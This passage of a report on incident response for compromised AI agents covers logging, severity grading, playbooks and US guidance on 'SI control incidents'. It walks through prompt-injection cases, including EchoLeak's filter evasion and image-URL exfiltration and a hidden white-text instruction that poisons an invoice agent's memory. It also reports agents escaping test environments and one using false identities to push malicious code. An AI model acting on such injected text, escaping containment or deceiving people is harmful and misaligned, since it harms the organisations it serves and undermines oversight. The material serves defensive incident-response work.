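# Incident response for compromised AI agents: logging, detection, containment, recovery and drills

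## What an agent compromise is and what incident response already offers

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and work towards a goal. Companies and public bodies use agents to sort email, write code, look up records and prepare payments. An agent compromise is an incident in which an outsider gains control of an agent's instructions, memory, tools or credentials, and can then act wherever the agent has permission. Incident response is the older discipline of noticing attacks of any kind, limiting the damage, working out what happened, restoring service and learning from the episode. Much of it applies to agents unchanged, but some of its assumptions do not, and the US agencies that write the standard guidance spent a good part of 2026 trying to establish which.

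Agents can also do damage with no outsider involved. An uninstructed action is a harmful or out-of-scope action that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take. Distinguishing an uninstructed action from an attack matters a great deal by the end of an investigation, but responders often cannot do so in the first hours, because both appear as the agent's own account doing something it should not have done.

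### The parts of an agent and how each can fail

The model only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the model's context, runs its tool calls and holds its settings. A tool call is a structured request, such as sending a given message to a given address, which the harness executes. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that outlasts any single task. When an agent acts in other systems, it uses an agent identity, meaning the account, keys and tokens that those systems accept as proof of permission.

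A run is one execution of the agent on one task. The harness combines the operator's instructions, the task and any relevant notes from memory into one text and passes it to the model. The model responds with a tool call. The harness executes the call with the agent's credentials and appends the result to the text, and the model produces the next call from the longer text. This repeats until the task is complete.

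Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. It works because language models do not separate instructions from other data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), which summarises a report by the Center for Internet Security. An attacker can type the instruction to the model directly, but with agents the attacker more often hides it in a web page, email or document that the agent will later retrieve. Training makes models better at resisting such text, but the Center's researchers judge that training alone does not protect enough. In one demonstration, the coding assistant Antigravity read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent code snippets and cloud key data to an outside address. Antigravity's default settings already allowed traffic to that address.

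Injected text becomes harder to remove once it reaches memory. The same researchers warn that an injection can poison an agent's database, persist across sessions and reach other applications that read from the same database. In Morris II, a research demonstration of a self-spreading prompt, a malicious email entered the database that an email assistant used for context. The assistant then wrote new emails containing both the malicious prompt and private information, so deleting the first email at that point would have achieved very little.

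An attacker who tampers with a tool controls the results the agent receives from it, and sometimes the description the model uses to infer what the tool is for. Attackers can also tamper with the software that contains the agent. In July 2025, an update to the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, included a prompt with instructions for the agent to delete files, terminate servers and remove cloud data. Amazon Web Services issued a patch two days later, according to Help Net Security.

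A thief who steals an agent's credentials can use them directly, without tricking the model. OpenCode, which offers a coding agent, told some users of its hosted service in autumn 2026 that their access keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other providers had leaked. About 1.4% of users were affected, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a night. This account comes from Lebanon24's Arabic-language news report *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which relays an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, a seller of identity security. Whoever sponsored the article, leaked keys are hard to shut off, because only the provider that issued a key can cancel it, and the account holder who must request this may not know about the leak.

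The last part that an attacker can compromise is the model. Someone with access to its training data or weights can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the input. A security team that rents its model from a provider can do little to find a backdoor, and in practice will check the other parts first.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-known case of prompt injection in a widely deployed product. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their own mail, files and chats, and in June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a way to make it leak that data. The attacker sent an ordinary-looking email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's injection filter. The recipient did not have to open the email. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search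 pulled the email into the model's context alongside internal documents.

The instructions then directed the model to find the most sensitive material in that context and write it into an image's web address. The recipient's browser fetched the image automatically through a Microsoft service that the page's security policy allowed, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and reported no affected customers. Researchers built EchoLeak as a working attack, and no criminal use has been reported. EchoLeak only leaked data, but the same kind of email could also cause an agent with the necessary access to change databases or prepare payments.

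### An invoice agent

A fictional company handles supplier invoices through an agent. The invoice agent reads a shared mailbox, queries a supplier database, prepares payments and stores supplier details between runs. It completes 20,000 runs a day with about ten tool calls each, or about 200,000 tool calls a day, more than two per second on average.

An agent receives an email with a normal-looking invoice from a real supplier. The email also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background below the signature, to replace the supplier's bank account with a new one and record the change as confirmed. The agent reads the email, looks up the supplier, prepares a payment to the new account and saves the new account number to memory. The next day, another run of the agent handles a genuine invoice from the same supplier. This run never reads the malicious email, but it retrieves the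 saved account number and sends the money to the attacker.

The agent used valid credentials and permitted tools, so there were no signs of a break-in, such as a malicious program or a failed login. Because more than the bank account may have been affected, the team has to consider the agent's reach, meaning all the systems and data its permissions allowed it to touch, whether or not it did. Here the reach covers every message in the mailbox, every supplier record and every pending payment.

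The team also has little time. At an even pace, the agent starts about 830 runs an hour, so if the team takes three hours to decide what to do, the agent will start roughly 2,500 more runs and make 25,000 more tool calls. Almost all of those runs will process legitimate invoices, which would be held up if the team stopped the agent.

### What conventional incident response supplies

The usual reference for incident response in the United States is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces it back to a predecessor of 1991, with a first edition in 2004 and a second revision in 2012. Most practitioners learned the trade from revision 2 and its cycle of four phases:

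1. Preparation: the team sets up people, tools and plans before anything happens.
2. Detection and analysis: it notices a possible incident and works out whether it is real and how bad it is.
3. Containment, eradication and recovery: containment stops further harm before the team fully knows the cause, eradication removes the cause and everything the incident left behind, and recovery restores normal service.
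4. Post-incident activity: the team reviews what happened and feeds the lessons back into preparation.

In April 2025 NIST replaced it with revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues). The new revision reorganised the guidance around the agency's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme that sorts all security work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect serve to prevent incidents, prepare for them and reduce their impact (Executive Gov, 2025). Detect, Respond and Recover cover discovering incidents, managing them and telling people about them. According to Nelson, the older editions helped an organisation build an incident response function, while revision 3 treats incident response as part of the whole security strategy. The four phases remain useful to a team in the middle of an incident,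 and people in the field still refer to them.

The human side of incident response mostly carries over to agents. Someone still has to be in command, with authority to switch off the invoice agent during working hours and accept a backlog of unpaid suppliers. Severity levels still decide who gets woken up, though for an agent they should take account of its reach as well as the damage found so far. The team still has to copy evidence before the repair destroys it, and record who handled the copies. A review afterwards is just as useful. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, devoted part of its AI incident response framework to alignment with revision 3, which suggests that practitioners would rather extend the old structure than replace it. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, wrote in the abstract of a talk for a workshop that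 NIST (2026) held in May that the four phases are proven, but that each needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent.

### Where the old assumptions fail

Conventional containment isolates the affected machine, such as by disconnecting a laptop that has malware. Executive Gov reported that participants at the same May workshop said this may not be enough for an agent, because an agent can work through many tools and connected services at once. Disconnecting the server that runs the invoice agent stops new runs there, but the agent's tokens still work from anywhere else, the payments it has already submitted may still go out, and the altered account number is still in memory for the next copy of the agent.

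Investigators of ordinary software also expect to reproduce a fault by running the same program on the same input. A language model can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so participants expected incidents to be hard to recreate. Suppose the hidden instruction in the supplier's email works on one run in ten. If the team replays the email 20 times and the replays are independent, the chance that all of them are harmless is 0.9^20, or about 12%. Getting that chance below 5% would take 29 replays, so a handful of harmless replays doesn't rule out the email as the cause.

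The third assumption is that there is an attacker to evict. In a conventional intrusion, the attacker has a foothold inside the network, and the response ends when that foothold is gone. But the person who emailed the invoice agent may never have had access to the company's systems. Responders instead have to remove a piece of text and every record it altered.

An uninstructed action involves no attacker, so responders have nobody to evict. For example, in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an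 opinion piece that recounts the tests, rightly warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products, because the testers had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards.

### The key practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST published guidance on this last kind of incident, jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defence. Several AI companies had disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped test environments. One of these incidents was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

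The text uses "SI", short for super intelligence, throughout. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced the term and requires federal agencies to write "SI" instead of "AI". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, so an "SI agent" is an AI agent.

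NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups ten practices into five stages, which match those of the older schemes fairly closely.

| SP 800-61 revision 2 | Framework functions in revision 3 | Key practices of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | Prepare: technical controls; organisational readiness |
| Detection and analysis | Detect | Detect: monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
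| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover | Respond: evidence; mitigation and shutdown. Recover: verified containment before a restart |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (its improvement category) | No separate stage; the after-action report falls under Recover |
| No separate phase | Respond and Recover (communication) | Report: affected parties; government; the public |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. CISA's description, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, which are quite different from an agent that handles a company's invoices.

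All ten practices are voluntary, but Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects them to become the standard by which others judge whether a developer or deployer acted reasonably. Green also expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Voluntary NIST documents have been used in similar ways before, so a deployer's lawyers would be sensible to read this one.

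The central term is "SI control incident", which means an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, and their purpose is to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

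The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. In a footnote, they count actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberately backdoored model as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The hidden email to the invoice agent therefore does not produce a control incident, however much money is lost. The definition could apply if the agent had changed the same bank account unprompted, perhaps to get past a mismatch between two records, and had broken its operator's rules in doing so.

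The agencies reason that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, as federal law already defines it. One event can be both, for instance when an agent breaks into a third party's system without direction. But a control incident can also fall outside computing altogether, as when an agent carries out unauthorised financial transactions or moves physical machinery. The slides in NIST's *AI Incident Management* divide the agency's work in the same way, with one workstream on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. On this view, prompt injection counts as an attack, so SP 800-61 already covers it.

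The sharpest objection comes from a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and by his own tally the true number is above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. None of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He also criticises the document for excluding prompt injection and for omitting from its list of things to monitor the identities, access grants and tokens that a deployed agent uses to do its work.

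His company sells security to the organisations he says the agencies neglected, and he is the only source for the tally of 80. The agencies did address victims in one practice, which has labs notify the parties whose systems their agents compromised. But a notification doesn't give the organisation that receives it a procedure to follow, so his objection holds on that point. Deployers do have some guidance of their own. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, reported on a document dated 30 April 2026 from the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends rolling agents out in increments, with rigorous monitoring and human oversight, but it deals mainly with adopting agents safely and much less with responding when one goes wrong.

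The BeyondTrust article that Lebanon24 relays describes a more practical difficulty. During an incident, the responder usually does not know why the agent acted and has only an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. If the invoice agent changes a bank account, the log entry looks the same whether a hidden instruction or the model's own poor reasoning caused the change, and the sensible first steps are the same too. The agencies' definition is useful for classifying and reporting an incident once the facts are known, but it cannot determine which playbook, or written procedure, a team opens first.

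### NIST's findings on its own guidance

NIST gave its own conclusions on the state of the guidance in Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026. The agency's announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), describes the report as a record of the views of more than 400 participants from government, industry and academia at the May workshop. Its conclusions are therefore informed opinion, not measurements of how existing procedures perform on real agent incidents.

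The participants still concluded that response life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, according to the report as quoted by MeriTalk. One reason is that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Another is that tools monitoring networks, computers and logins may miss a prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour, since neither has to look unusual at those levels. Participants wanted records of the agent's reasoning and execution to fill this gap.

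Participants also worried about evidence. The records a deployer needs are often held by a model provider, a cloud company or a reseller, who may have no duty to hand them over quickly, so participants called for contracts that settle audit rights and notification in advance. The records can also be dangerous to keep. Investigators most want prompts, outputs and tool calls, which for the invoice agent would contain thousands of supplier messages and bank details.

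NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 in response. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part A would cover the hidden email and Part B an unprompted change of bank account, so responders will still need a way to start before they know which part applies. NIST also plans to examine its guidance on log management and on sharing threat information, and to set up a community of practitioners that could run workshops and tabletop exercises. It has set no deadlines for these documents.

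## Preparing the inventory, the roles and the playbooks

In any agent incident, responders first need to know which accounts the agent uses, what depends on it and who may switch it off, so somebody has to write this down before the alert. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Robert Saul (2025) draws on the cases his team at Amazon Web Services handles for customers, and attributes the fastest responses to better preparation rather than to more tools or bigger teams. (The slides are from NIST's workshop of May 2026, so the 2025 on the cover looks like a mistake.) Saul gives no figures, so this is a practitioner's impression from those cases.

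### The agent inventory

An agent inventory lists every agent an organisation runs, with the facts a responder would need about each. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) warns that agents can be harder to find than servers, because AI functions often sit inside existing applications without a label. A panel of experts wrote the guide for security practitioners with no deep knowledge of AI. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities.

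OWASP recommends a very broad inventory that extends to training data, processors and bias tests. A company that rents its model can start with a much shorter entry. This one is for the invoice agent:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; the payments team leader is the deputy |
| Purpose | Paying suppliers; 20,000 runs a day |
| Model and version | Rented from an outside provider; exact version and date of last change |
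| Tools | Read mailbox, query supplier database, prepare payment, read and write memory |
| Data sources | Shared mailbox (anyone can write to it), supplier database (purchasing staff), memory (the agent itself) |
| Agent identities | Mailbox token, database account, payment system key, model provider key; who can cancel each |
| Downstream agents and systems | Payment system; later runs of the same agent, through memory |
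| Shutdown procedure | Pause new runs, hold the payment queue, cancel the four credentials; the platform engineer on call does this; date of last test |

The entry records who can write to each data source, because anyone with write access can plant an instruction there. It also records who can cancel each credential, because that may be an outside company, as the OpenCode leak showed.

An inventory entry goes out of date as soon as someone adds a tool or changes the model. In its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), Japan's AI Safety Institute wants developers and providers to record a system's components and dependencies during development and update the record at every change. The book builds on the "SBOM for AI", a machine-readable parts list that the G7 countries are promoting. The Institute acknowledges that a parts list doesn't cover how the system behaves once it is running.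 Monitoring also depends on the inventory because, according to SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*, nobody can distinguish a legitimate new use from an agent exceeding its authority without a registry of what each agent should be doing.

### Four steps for one system

Saul advises teams to pick one AI system and prepare it in four steps. The first is to catalogue its non-human identities, including those of agents. AI systems create these in six forms: service accounts, API keys, OAuth tokens (which let one application act in another), trust between agents, pipeline credentials and the secrets of the software that coordinates agents. In his experience, they never appear in the asset lists that responders use. When an attacker takes one, the team can't say what it opens, how to revoke it or which part of the business would stop if they revoked it. He wants each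 identity to have a named owner and a tested revocation procedure.

The team then maps the data flows from end to end, including any output that later returns as input. A map of the invoice agent would clearly show data passing from one run into memory and then into the next run.

The next step is to document failure modes, which means writing down how the system degrades and where a compromise could pass for normal behaviour. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the entry for the invoice agent might be "new account number, confirmed only in the email that supplied it".

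Finally, the team builds one containment decision tree. For each option, such as revoking credentials, isolating a component or falling back to another system, it records the harm to the business and who is authorized to accept it. Saul has seen customers improvise containment and do more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent can corrupt data in downstream systems, and isolating a database can take down production.

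The decision tree for the invoice agent could begin with whether the payments are still in a queue. If they are, the team holds the queue, and the head of accounts payable can accept the resulting delay of a few hours for suppliers. If the payments go out immediately, the finance director decides whether to stop the agent, which would leave about 830 invoices an hour to pile up. Saul also asks for the risk of doing nothing, which here is that a later run pays the false account.

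### Who decides

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a matrix of responsibilities. The incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. Engineers carry out both tasks and lead the technical investigation. Lawyers are consulted before the model goes offline and are accountable for what the organisation tells outsiders.

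The matrix has no column for the agent's owner. Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, written for state agencies, makes the owner responsible for activating the response plan and accountable for leading the investigation. Any member of staff who suspects an incident reports it to the owner and preserves the evidence. For an agent that handles money, CoSAI's arrangement seems safer. The head of accounts payable may hesitate to stop the agent because they will also have to answer for the backlog. The owner should supply the cost of each option and leave the choice to the commander or, above an agreed sum, to someone more senior.

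The platform team, which runs the harness and manages the credentials, carries out the shutdown. The model provider makes no decisions for its customer, but only the provider can search its own logs or explain a change in the model.

For a company with fewer than 200 employees, OWASP suggests a response team of five to seven people, most of whom have other jobs. For a company with up to 2,000, it suggests eight to 15 people. Every contact needs a backup. OWASP also recommends a communication channel outside the company's own systems, such as Signal. A separate channel matters more when an agent may be compromised, because the invoice agent, for example, would read anything responders sent to the shared mailbox.

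The October key practices cover the same topics under organisational readiness. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists inbound reporting channels among the preparations, so that outsiders can report problems. In the invoice case, the unpaid supplier might well be the first to notice, and would probably complain to the mailbox that the agent processes. The agencies also want independent auditors to assess an operator's controls, monitoring and detection, according to The Vanguard USA. They say a run or deployment should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

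### What the customer needs in the contract

CoSAI divides the work between providers and consumers. Providers (model developers, agent developers and interface hosts) are responsible for model robustness, server security and standard safeguards. Consumers (application developers and the organisations that use the applications) control prompts and context, filter content within the application, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

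Detection is hard to assign to the consumer because of the gap in evidence that worried NIST's workshop participants. If a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor keeps the trajectory (the ordered record of what the agent read, wrote and did), as the Mitiga co-founder points out in TechRadar. The consumer has only the logs of its own identity, cloud and data systems. A company that runs its own harness is better off because every prompt and response passes through software it controls.

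The AI Safety Institute illustrates the problem with a hypothetical case in which a planning agent reads an external report containing a hidden instruction and ships goods at night without authorisation. The model's developer says the model is working normally, the company that supplied the agent blames an unexpected command, and the user never learns the cause. The Institute also cites a United Nations model law on automated contracts, which attributes an automated system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. In a country that has adopted such a rule, the action is attributed to the customer if the contract does not address the matter.

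OWASP tells customers to review their provider's notification duties, liability clauses and audit rights, but puts this under post-incident activity, when it is too late to negotiate. Before signing, a customer should ask for:

- prompts, outputs and tool calls for named runs within hours, and a minimum period for which the provider keeps them
- warning before the provider changes the model version, and prompt notice of the provider's own breaches
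- a contact available at all hours who can cancel keys and preserve evidence
- audit rights, and a written account of the cause after an incident

Small customers often have to take the standard terms, but they can still keep their own copies wherever the harness is theirs. Teams that plan to examine the evidence with a commercial model should arrange that in advance. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warns that a commercial model's safety controls can block attack material during a crisis, and that setting up a substitute takes weeks.

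### Three guides compared

Of the three guides, CoSAI's is the most useful to a responder during an incident. It lists containment measures by type of system: disabling tools and tightening authorisation for an agent, and resetting the memory and isolating sessions for a model with memory. It also has six sample playbooks in CACAO, a standard format that lets software execute the steps. Many of its other entries are only a few words long, so a team would have to work out the details itself.

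OWASP's guide is more useful before an incident. Besides the inventory and team structures, it includes a method for grading severity, target response times, and separate advice for attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers.

The Japanese book offers two criteria instead of procedures. Observability is how well a team can monitor the system's basis for decisions, its internal state and its data flows in real time. Controllability is how far the team can limit the effects of what the system does. A team needs both, because without controllability it can recognise trouble but not intervene, and without observability it can't identify the cause and tends to shut down too much. For example, if the company can stop the invoice agent but can't find out which run saved the false account number, it will probably stop everything. The criteria are good for finding gaps in a design,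 but they don't tell responders what to do during an incident. The Institute calls the book a conceptual framework and expects implementation guides to follow.

None of the three seems to have a published test in a real incident or a timed exercise. OWASP's guide rests on its panel's judgement, the Japanese scenarios are hypothetical, and the case studies in CoSAI's framework cover attacks that predate it.

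### CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection

CoSAI wrote its prompt-injection playbook for any system built on a language model. The steps are:

1. A filter scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates. If it finds nothing, the playbook ends.
2. If it finds something, the responder determines where the text came from.
3. The response depends on the source:
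   - For text that a user typed, suspend the session and have a person review the prompt history.
   - For text in retrieved content, apply stricter checks to the documents, rank them again or remove the content.
   - For text in the agent's configuration, take the agent offline and start a security review.
4. Alert the security operations centre and send it the trace.
5. Record the incident in the internal register.

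This is reasonable for a chatbot. In the invoice case, the filter might well miss the email, since a request to update a supplier's bank details is ordinary business and may not match any known template. If the filter does catch it, the email counts as retrieved content, so the responder removes it and alerts the security centre. But no step deals with what the agent did after reading the email, so the agent keeps running with the false account number in its memory and pays the attacker the next day.

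CoSAI has a separate playbook for poisoned memory. The team suspends access to the affected part of the memory, compares the suspect entries with earlier harmless ones, and deletes or relabels the bad ones. But the prompt-injection playbook doesn't link to it, although CACAO allows one playbook to call another. The prompt-injection playbook also needs editing before software could run it reliably, because it uses a "decision" step and an "incident-response" playbook type, and neither is in CoSAI's lists of what CACAO supports.

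A version for the invoice agent would need more steps before the incident goes into the register. The team would hold any payment the run had prepared, list the tool calls it made after reading the email, start the memory playbook if the run had saved anything to memory, and search for other runs that read the same email or note. Each step would also need a named owner, which CoSAI's version lacks.

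### Grading severity

OWASP scores an incident from 1 to 4 on several dimensions, such as the effect on the system's function and on data, and takes the highest score as the grade, so one catastrophic effect makes the whole incident critical. Microsoft cautions that severity is hard to quantify simply, since a model that gets medical facts wrong is more serious than one that gets trivia wrong. The commander therefore still needs to use judgement, with the grade as a guide.

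OWASP's highest-score rule also works with three questions better suited to agents: what the agent can reach, what it has already done and whether anyone can undo it. The third question fits the joint guidance from the five countries' cyber agencies. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies want deployers to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The cut-offs below are a starting point, and each organisation should set its own.

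| Score | What the agent can reach | What it has done | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | Public or test data, read only | Nothing outside its task | Nothing to undo |
| 2 (moderate) | Internal data, or changes in one system | Read data it did not need | Yes, the team can do it alone |
| 3 (high) | Confidential data, or changes in several systems | Changed records that people or other runs rely on | Only with an outsider's help |
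| 4 (critical) | Payments, bulk personal data or physical equipment | Sent money or confidential data outside, or injured someone | No |

In the first hour, the team may know only what the agent can reach, which the inventory lists, so the team bases the initial severity grade on reach. Reach stops affecting the grade once the team has accounted for every run that the incident could have affected.

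The invoice agent can make payments, so the incident opens as critical. Suppose the company notices on the first afternoon, while the payment is still in the queue. The agent has changed a record that later runs rely on, which scores 3. The team can cancel the payment and delete the note without outside help, which scores 2. Once the team confirms that no other run read the email or the note, it lowers the grade to high. If the company notices a day later, the payment has gone out and the incident stays critical, even if the bank can recall it.

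OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are to contain it within 15 minutes and restore service within eight hours. The invoice agent would start about 210 more runs in those 15 minutes, and an eight-hour stoppage would delay nearly 6,700 invoices. The company won't want that disruption for every suspicious email, so someone has to assess an alert before declaring an incident. The company could also require a person to release each payment, which would cut the agent's reach to 3, and its incidents would no longer open as critical.

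## What an agent deployment should log

Investigators can only use records that someone chose to keep before the incident. Most companies keep firewall logs of network connections, host logs of the programs running on each machine, and login records. On the day of the malicious invoice, the firewall log would show the harness connecting to the mail server, the model provider, the supplier database and the payment system, as it does all day. The host log would show the usual program, and the login records would show valid tokens. The only unusual thing was a sentence in an email, and none of these logs contains email text.

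The participants in NIST's May workshop wanted extra records for this reason. They also discussed how to trace an action across the workflows of several agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The older logs are still worth keeping because some incidents produce odd traffic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* describes one such incident in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

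### What to record at each layer

The four streams of records that CoSAI names for AI systems are a good start: prompt logs, model inference activity, tool executions and changes to memory. Inference activity covers each call to the model, including the model's version, its output and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). CoSAI's framework also lists useful fields, including the identity behind an action and the documents the system retrieved. The list, which CoSAI presents as partial, has no field for memory changes or for calls that the harness refused.

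The harness should save the exact input, settings and raw output of every model call, along with the model's written reasoning if the provider returns it. CoSAI stresses the raw output because a team that saved only the prompt can't reliably regenerate what the agent did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into system-related factors such as training data, contextual factors such as prompt injection, and cognitive factors such as a misunderstood request. An investigator needs the input and, ideally, the reasoning to tell whether the agent followed a hidden instruction or misunderstood a request, but public incident reports usually omit both.

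When the harness joins instructions, emails and notes into one text, it can be hard to tell where each passage came from. The harness should therefore label each passage when inserting it, with the source, the time of retrieval and an identifier. The identifier is the message ID for an email, or the note's ID and the run that wrote it for a memory note. Investigators can then search for a message ID to find every run that read that email. The harness should also save a copy of each web page, because an attacker can remove a malicious instruction from the page after the agent has read it.

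The log should include the arguments and results of each tool call, since a tampered tool can mislead the agent through its result even when the call was harmless.

Refused calls are easy to overlook because the system they target has no record of them. If the harness blocks the invoice agent from releasing a payment, the payment system never receives the request. According to the National Law Review, the October key practices call for operators to keep rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation needs them. The calls that follow a refusal are just as important, since the agent may look for another way to take the blocked action.

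For each change to the agent's memory, the log should record the old value, the new value, the run that made the change and the sources that run had read. It should also record each time a run reads a memory entry. Without a record of reads, the team could find the run that saved a false account number but not the run that used it the next day.

Each record should also identify the operator's instructions, tool descriptions, permission rules, harness and model in use. A customer with such records could have listed the runs that used the malicious Amazon Q update. A model provider may put a new version behind an old name, so the log should include both the name the harness requested and the version that was used.

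The last layer is authority. The authority for an action passes through a sequence of people, agents and services called a delegation chain. Infosecurity Magazine recommends giving each agent a unique identity, because shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make it hard to establish who acted. It also recommends recording the permissions in force at the time of each action and why the system allowed it: the decision, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval. Separate policy software should make and record that decision, because if the model decides what it may do, the explanation comes from the component that may be compromised.

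### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is the nearest thing to a common format. It defines field names that different monitoring products can share. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many companies already use to monitor ordinary software. It records each operation as a timed "span", and all the spans from one run can share a trace ID. The conventions for generative AI define operations such as invoking an agent, retrieving data and executing a tool, and include fields for the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the data source and the model.

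The conventions are still marked "Development", so the names can change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.40 added a span for retrieval. The conventions now have their own repository and, according to TrueFoundry, another vendor, are evolving independently.

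OpenTelemetry advises that software built on version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions keep using the old names by default until the user switches to the new ones. That avoids breaking existing dashboards, but two agents in the same company can then log the same fact under different names. A search for one name will miss the other, so the team should save the version of the conventions with each span and translate old names when the records arrive.

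A more serious problem for responders is that logging the text is optional. The fields for the model's input messages and the operator's instructions are "Opt-In", so a deployment on default settings may record how many tokens the invoice agent read but not the hidden instruction. There are good privacy reasons for that default, but a team that first discovers during an incident that the text wasn't logged can't recover it.

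The conventions also don't cover delegation. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it or under what constraints, which an auditor wants to know. A deployer has to add its own fields to record this.

### One record from the invoice agent

The record below covers the moment the invoice agent saved the false bank account. OpenTelemetry would spread these details over several spans with one trace ID, but this example combines them for readability. Names that begin with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry's conventions, and the company added the rest.

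| Field | Value | Use to a responder |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 10:42:07.318 UTC | Places the action in a timeline |
| Trace ID | `run-08917` | Links every action in this run |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `execute_tool` | Marks this as a tool call |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.version` | `invoice-agent`, `4.2` | Identifies the software |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Exact version that the provider returned | Shows whether the model had changed |
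| `gen_ai.tool.name` | `memory_write` | Identifies the tool |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Supplier 20417; account ending 7731; status "confirmed" | Shows what the agent asked for |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Saved as note 55102, version 3 | Shows what the tool returned |
| Previous value | Account ending 0294 | Allows the team to restore it |
| Sources read | Email, with message ID, outside sender and time; supplier record 20417 | Leads back to the malicious email |
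| Configuration | Instructions 12; tool descriptions 7; harness 2.9 | Shows what the agent was running |
| Agent identity | ID of the memory store token, without the token itself | Shows which credential to cancel |
| Delegation chain | Head of accounts payable, job scheduler, invoice agent | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Authorisation | Allowed under policy 3; no human approval required | Shows which rule let the change through |
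| Receipt | Entry number in the memory store's own log | Allows a check against a second record |
| Record number and hash | 89,214 that day, with its hash | Helps to reveal later tampering |

The row for sources read is the most valuable here because it shows that the new account number appeared in an outside email while the supplier record still had the old one. The authorisation row shows the weakness in the policy, which let the agent mark a bank account as confirmed when nobody had confirmed it.

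### The agent's account and the receiving system's log

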